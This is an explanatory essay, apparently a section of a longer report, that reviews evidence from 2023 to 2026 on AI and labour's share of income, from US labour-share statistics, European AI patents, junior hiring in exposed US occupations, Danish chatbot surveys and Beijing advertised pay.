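As labour's share of income shrinks, pay gaps contribute less to inequality in total income. Milanovic gives approximate Gini coefficients of 0.4 for pay and 0.8 for capital income. Assuming the same people rank highest in both, halving the Gini of pay lowers the Gini of total income from 0.56 to 0.44 if labour receives 60 percent of income, but only from 0.76 to 0.74 if labour receives 10 percent. In the second case, halving the Gini of capital income would lower the total to 0.40. Restrepo accordingly suggests paying everyone an income from the gains, or treating computing power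 as a public resource and sharing its returns.

A country can share those returns only if it can collect them. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) compares countries that own AI companies with countries that pay foreign ones for their services. In the simulations, a wealth tax greatly reduces inequality in the countries where the owners live. In the countries that pay foreign companies, about an eighth of output leaves as licence fees, and foreigners gradually come to own about 70 percent of the capital, which a tax on residents' wealth does not cover.

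## What pay, hiring and the labour share show so far (2023–2026)

Most of the models described above predict that AI will raise capital's share of income. In the United States, that share is higher than at any time since records began in 1947, but most of the rise happened before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The evidence on pay is more limited, and so far the pattern looks little like the one after 1980.

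### The record low in labour's share

Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said on 12 November 2026 that workers' share of US national income had fallen to a record low of 52.8 percent in the second quarter, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). The figure actually comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' nonfarm business series, which excludes owner-occupied housing, so more expensive homes can't explain the fall.

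The bureau had already replaced the figure when Barr spoke. *U.S. businesses produced more per hour* (Nordqvist, 2026) reported the bureau's first estimate of labour's share in the second quarter, 52.9 percent, published in August. The bureau then lowered it to 52.8. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 5 November after the yearly revision of the national accounts, put the share at 53.0 percent in the third quarter, the lowest in the series. The revised second-quarter figure must therefore be at least that high. It rose partly because the bureau now estimates that hourly pay and benefits grew at an annual rate of 4.0 percent in the second quarter, up from 2.6.

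These revisions are small, but so are the recent changes in labour's share. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had put the share at 53.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025, so it fell by less than a percentage point in the next three quarters.

The long decline is much clearer. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, shows the same series falling from a peak of 66.2 percent in 1960 to mostly 54 to 57 percent since 2010. According to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), Barr says the decline began in 2001, sped up after the pandemic and was particularly steep over the past year. He attributes part of the decline to changes in how statisticians divide income between labour and capital, but says a downward trend remains after adjusting for them.

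### How much of the fall AI could explain

Given these dates, AI could account for at most about four of the 13 percentage points the labour share has lost since 1960. That figure assumes AI caused the entire drop from 57 percent, the top of the range since 2010, to 53.0 percent, with no other cause contributing.

In *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, Roytburg (2026) reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains behind the recent fall in the labour share largely predate AI. He attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending and tighter cost control, including less hiring after firms overhired following the pandemic. Corporate profit margins have reached a record 14.9 percent of GDP. Daco thinks AI has so far only helped to concentrate the gains in fewer firms.

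The official data fit this view fairly well. Output per hour has grown by 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, faster than the 1.5 percent of the previous business cycle but no faster than the average since 1947. Labour's share was stable for much of that longer period, so productivity growth at this rate does not have to lower labour's share. But pay is now lagging behind productivity. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, productivity rose by 2.1 percent, while hourly pay and benefits rose by only 1.0 percent after inflation.

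According to Phillips, JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli found that the return on capital at nonfinancial companies was higher after the pandemic than before it and had stayed high into early 2026. Moll and colleagues' model predicts a higher return when automation raises the demand for capital, but higher markups could also produce one. If the return rose around the time of the pandemic, generative AI came too late to have started the rise, though it could be helping to sustain it.

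### The data-centre argument

AI could also lower labour's share without automating any jobs. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, argues that spending on data centres is crowding out investment in almost every other sector, especially housing construction and manufacturing. A data centre uses a vast amount of capital but employs very few people. The same money spent on a factory, an office building or a distribution centre would create many more jobs, so moving investment into AI lowers the demand for labour. Krugman expects slower wage growth, and possibly falling real wages, but not mass unemployment.

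In this account, labour's share could fall for two reasons. The first is a change in the mix of industries. Suppose workers receive 10 percent of the value that data centres add, compared with 53 percent in business as a whole. If data centres' share of business value added rises by one percentage point, labour's share falls by about 0.4 points, even if nothing changes in any other industry.

The second effect comes from the industries that lose investment, where each worker has less equipment. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below one, as most studies find, capital's share of income rises when capital becomes scarcer. With an elasticity of 0.75, a 3 percent fall in capital per worker lowers labour's share by about a quarter of a percentage point. With an elasticity above one, the same fall would raise labour's share.

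These are illustrations, but they show that the data-centre boom could plausibly explain a fall of under a point in 2026, though not the much larger decline before the boom. Krugman does not claim otherwise, and says the economy had already been rewarding wealth over work for 25 years.

The argument depends on a limited supply of capital. If AI companies can draw on savings from abroad, they take less investment away from other sectors. The effect on jobs may also be delayed, because building a data centre employs many more people than running one. Roytburg cites a Chicago manager in the Federal Reserve's survey of business conditions who said that data centres were keeping construction and manufacturing busy and the industry would otherwise be in recession.

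Much of the equipment is imported, which limits how many American jobs the boom creates. Net imports of the large computers used for AI reached an annual rate of 450 billion dollars in mid-2026, up from about 50 billion until 2023. An imported server raises investment and imports by the same amount, and imports are subtracted from GDP, so buying one adds nothing to GDP and has no direct effect on labour's share. The effect on labour's share comes later, when the server begins to earn income for its owner.

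Part of the income from a server only pays for replacing it, because AI hardware becomes obsolete quickly. If an economy's capital shifts from buildings to servers, its gross labour share will therefore fall even if owners' income after depreciation does not rise.

Krugman's argument has no clear implication for pay gaps. If housing and factory construction shrink, demand would fall mostly for workers without degrees, which would widen the college premium. But electricians and builders with the skills data centres need could gain. The effect on total income is easier to predict because ownership is concentrated. In the Federal Reserve's 2025 survey of household finances, the wealthiest tenth of households held nearly three-quarters of all wealth and the bottom half about 2 percent, EconoTimes reports.

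Whether capital keeps gaining may depend on competition between AI companies. Barr described one future in which AI becomes cheap and widely available, so that small businesses and their workers benefit, and another in which a few firms and their investors keep the gains. Daco compares AI with the technology of the 1990s, when a handful of companies profited first, then cheaper software spread through the economy and wages grew. He sees no guarantee that AI will follow the same course.

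### AI patents and labour's share in Europe

National figures can't separate AI from everything else that changed after the pandemic. Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2025), in *AI innovation and the labor share in European regions*, instead compared regions that developed AI at different rates. They counted AI patent applications in 273 European regions between 2000 and 2017 and estimated how labour's share changed as a region's stock of patents grew. In simplified form, their long-run equation is

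$$\ln s_{L} = \alpha \,\ln(\text{AI patents per worker}) + \text{controls} + \text{region and year effects}$$

The region effects remove permanent differences between regions, such as Bavaria and Sicily, and the year effects remove changes common to all regions, such as the financial crisis. In most versions, α is between −0.01 and −0.02. It shrinks to −0.005 when the researchers measure patents relative to value added instead of employment.

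Minniti and colleagues describe this as a fall of 0.5 to 1.6 percent in labour's share each time AI patents double. That slightly overstates the effect, because an α of −0.016 in a logarithmic equation implies a fall of 1.1 percent per doubling, not 1.6 percent. They estimate that AI lowered labour's share by only 0.09 to 0.31 percentage points in total, from an average of 52 percent.

Unlike AI patents, patents in computing and telecommunications went with a higher labour share, as did non-AI patents in general. Labour's share was also slightly higher in regions with more fixed capital per worker. AI's negative effect remained after the researchers controlled for these factors, so it does not simply reflect a region becoming more innovative or capital-intensive.

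There are still reasons to doubt that the patents themselves caused the fall. The typical region had a stock of only 0.7 AI patents per million workers, so doubling it would add less than one patent per million workers, which could hardly change how local firms divide their income. If the patents were responsible, the effect should also be much stronger in the regions with the most AI activity, but Minniti and colleagues found that it was only slightly stronger there. AI patents may instead be a sign of some other change in these regions' economies.

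Another problem is that the data assign each patent to the region of the company that applied for it. If a company records its profits at headquarters and employs most of its staff elsewhere, successful inventions will lower the labour share around headquarters, even if they displace no workers.

Workers at all levels of education received a smaller share of income as AI patents grew, but those with high or medium education lost the most. Their share of employment did not change, so Minniti and colleagues attribute the loss to lower pay. Pay also fell for workers with little education, but a small rise in their employment offset part of the loss. This differs from the pattern after 1980, when automation mainly hurt people without degrees.

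The evidence on pay is weaker than the evidence on labour's share, because the researchers had no direct data on what each region's employers paid workers with different levels of education. They estimated it from national averages for each industry and the region's mix of industries. The estimate of graduates' pay in a region can therefore fall because its mix of industries changed, even if no employer there cut pay.

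In *AI innovation and labor market polarization*, Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2026) find that AI lowered employers' spending on highly skilled workers relative to low-skilled workers by nearly 7 percent on average. About half of this fall came from relative wages and half from relative employment, so the pay gap narrowed by perhaps 3 or 4 percent. Most of the effect came from countries that specialise in AI.

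All of this concerns an earlier kind of AI. The patents in the 2025 study covered technologies such as image recognition, product recommendations and voice assistants, and the data end five years before ChatGPT's release.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on generative AI comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used monthly data from ADP, the largest US payroll processor, and ranked occupations by their exposure to AI. From late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The estimated relative fall for young workers was 13 percent in the first version, from August 2025, and 16 percent in a revision that November.

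Employment of young workers fell mainly in occupations where people used AI to automate tasks, with no similar fall where people mostly used it to assist them. Pay hardly changed, so employers seem to have adjusted by employing fewer young people rather than paying them less.

The main alternative explanation is interest rates. The Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and had raised them from near zero to above 5 percent by mid-2023. Technology companies that had hired heavily when rates were low cut back. Brynjolfsson and colleagues addressed this by comparing young workers in jobs more and less exposed to AI at the same firm in the same month. This comparison removes the effect of higher borrowing costs if they make a firm cut all its jobs by the same proportion.

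It does not remove the effect of higher interest rates if they hit some jobs harder than others. Training a junior programmer costs money now and pays off years later, so higher rates make it less attractive, whereas a new cashier becomes useful within days. Higher rates could therefore reduce junior hiring in the skilled office jobs that are most exposed to AI. If rates are the cause, hiring should recover once they come down, but if AI is the cause, losses should continue as the technology improves.

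In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Lichtinger and Hosseini compared firms instead of occupations, using online CVs and job advertisements covering about 62 million workers at 285,000 US firms. They counted a firm as an AI adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. From early 2023, adopters' junior employment fell relative to other firms', by about 8 percent after six quarters, while their senior employment kept growing. Most of the fall came from slower hiring, not dismissals.

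This measure comes closer to actual use of AI than occupational exposure does, but firms that adopt AI tend to be larger and more technically advanced, so they may have been more likely to over-hire during the pandemic. The timing also raises doubts, because the gap opened within months of ChatGPT's release, before most firms could have reorganised their work around it. Some firms may have stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to replace them. The losses would then be an effect of AI, but not evidence of what it could do at the time.

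*Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 Anthropic study that found a 14 percent drop in hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds. It also cites an International Monetary Fund study that found AI skills brought higher pay but reduced entry-level hiring by 3.6 percent. Barr says there has been "relatively little displacement" so far, but sees signs that AI may be replacing younger, less experienced workers in some sectors.

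### Denmark's missing effect

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found no such losses in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants and teachers, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots had no detectable effect on pay or hours. The first version of the study ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent, and a later version ruled out effects larger than 2 percent two years after ChatGPT's launch. Users saved only about 3 percent of their working time, and very little of that gain reached their pay.

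This conflicts less with the American results than it seems to. If workers aged 22 to 25 make up 8 percent of an occupation and their employment falls by 16 percent, that alone lowers total employment by only 1.3 percent. A loss that size could easily go undetected in an average that rules out only effects above 2 percent.

Comparing users with non-users also has the same weakness as comparing firms with and without robots. If AI lowers the price of translation, translators who don't use it lose income too, and the comparison may show no effect. Humlum and Vestergaard compared workplaces as well, which helps, but competing employers of workers in the same occupation face the same market.

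The Danish surveys also date from 2023 and 2024, when chatbots could draft text and answer questions but could not complete whole projects. AI agents can now complete many of these, as the Remote Labor Index results above show. The study is strong evidence that early chatbots changed pay very little, but weak evidence about the agents that firms use now.

### From hiring to the pay gap

Junior hiring can fall without widening the pay gap, and the fall can even raise average pay. Suppose an occupation has 80 senior workers earning 120,000 dollars and 20 juniors earning 70,000, for an average of 110,000. If junior employment falls by 16 percent, the average rises to about 111,300, although nobody has had a raise. Researchers who use average pay in exposed occupations could mistake this increase for a benefit of AI.

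The effect on pay inequality depends on where the juniors who aren't being hired end up. If they take jobs in shops and restaurants, they increase competition for low-paid work, as displaced factory and office workers did after 1980. If they find other graduate jobs at slightly lower pay, the college premium narrows. Payroll data that only count young workers in each occupation can't distinguish between these outcomes.

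The lost junior jobs also cannot explain much of the fall in labour's share. If workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations earn 1 percent of all pay, a 16 percent fall in their employment, with output unchanged, would lower labour's share by less than 0.1 percentage points.

### Advertised pay in Beijing

The clearest recent finding on pay comes from Beijing, where He and colleagues collected almost 5 million job advertisements from 2018 to 2024. They had five language models rate how exposed 1,605 occupations were to generative AI. They compared advertised pay across 1,383 neighbourhoods, using each neighbourhood's exposure in 2018 so that later changes in hiring could not affect the measure.

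After ChatGPT's release, advertised pay in neighbourhoods one standard deviation more exposed to AI fell by about 13 percent relative to the others. The most exposed neighbourhoods are the city's technology and finance districts, where pay is highest, so the pay gap between them and the rest narrowed. Demand for educated workers there kept rising even as pay fell. He and his colleagues suggest that AI may have made skilled tasks easier, much as Althoff and Reichardt's model predicts, and that too many graduates may have been competing for the same jobs.

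But Beijing's technology sector had other troubles in these years. The government tightened regulation of technology companies from 2021, the pandemic disrupted business until 2023 and the property market slumped. Pay in the most exposed neighbourhoods peaked in 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release. When He and colleagues controlled for each neighbourhood's dependence on the industries involved, the estimated fall was slightly larger, at 14 percent. But software companies were both a main target of the new regulation and among the firms most exposed to AI, so the two effects are hard to separate.

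The size and persistence of the effect are also uncertain. The estimated fall was 17.5 percent in 2023 but only about 10 percent in 2024, when it was no longer statistically significant. In a simpler analysis, exposure was associated with higher pay for less educated workers and lower pay for the most educated. But that analysis also implies that a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure more than doubles pay on average, which is hard to believe. When the researchers tested the role of education with the stricter before-and-after method, the estimate had the expected sign but was not significant.

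Advertisements also show what employers offer new recruits, not what existing staff earn. If firms held down pay for new recruits but protected everyone else's, advertised pay would fall much further than actual pay.

### Patents, exposure and use

Some of the disagreement between these studies comes from how they measure AI. Patents show where companies invent AI, which may not be where people use it. Exposure ratings show which jobs AI could affect, but employment in those jobs may fall for other reasons. Data on actual use are the most direct measure, but they miss effects on people who do not use AI.

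| Study | Measure of AI | Place and period | Labour share | Pay or jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minniti and colleagues, 2025 | Patents | European regions, 2000–2017 | Falls slightly | High- and middle-educated lose most |
| Minniti and colleagues, 2026 | AI innovation | European regions | Not reported | Skilled workers' relative pay falls |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Occupational exposure | United States, to 2025 | Not studied | Fewer young workers, little change in pay |
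| Lichtinger and Hosseini | Adoption, from job advertisements | United States, 2015–2025 | Not studied | Fewer junior workers |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Use reported by workers | Denmark, to 2024 | Not studied | No detectable average effect |
| He and colleagues | Neighbourhood exposure | Beijing, 2020–2024 | Not studied | Advertised pay falls in well-paid districts |

None of these studies finds both a rising capital share and widening pay gaps, the post-1980 pattern, in the same place and period. The two papers on European regions come closest to testing for both, and they find that capital's share rose while the gap between skilled and unskilled pay narrowed. Rockall and colleagues predicted this combination for AI, but the European evidence comes from patents that predate the technology they had in mind.

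Similarly, labour's share in the United States reached its record low in 2026, a year when, as Wolfers noted, weekly earnings had risen fastest for low-wage workers. Two national trends over one year are weak evidence about AI's effects, especially since much of the fall in labour's share came earlier. It is also too soon to expect a falling labour share and rising pay inequality to appear together, since they moved at different times after 1980.

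Danish data could provide a better test, because the records Humlum used to study robots show both a firm's labour share and how its wages are divided between occupations. A similar study of firms that adopt AI agents could show whether the two still change together, and which workers lose.
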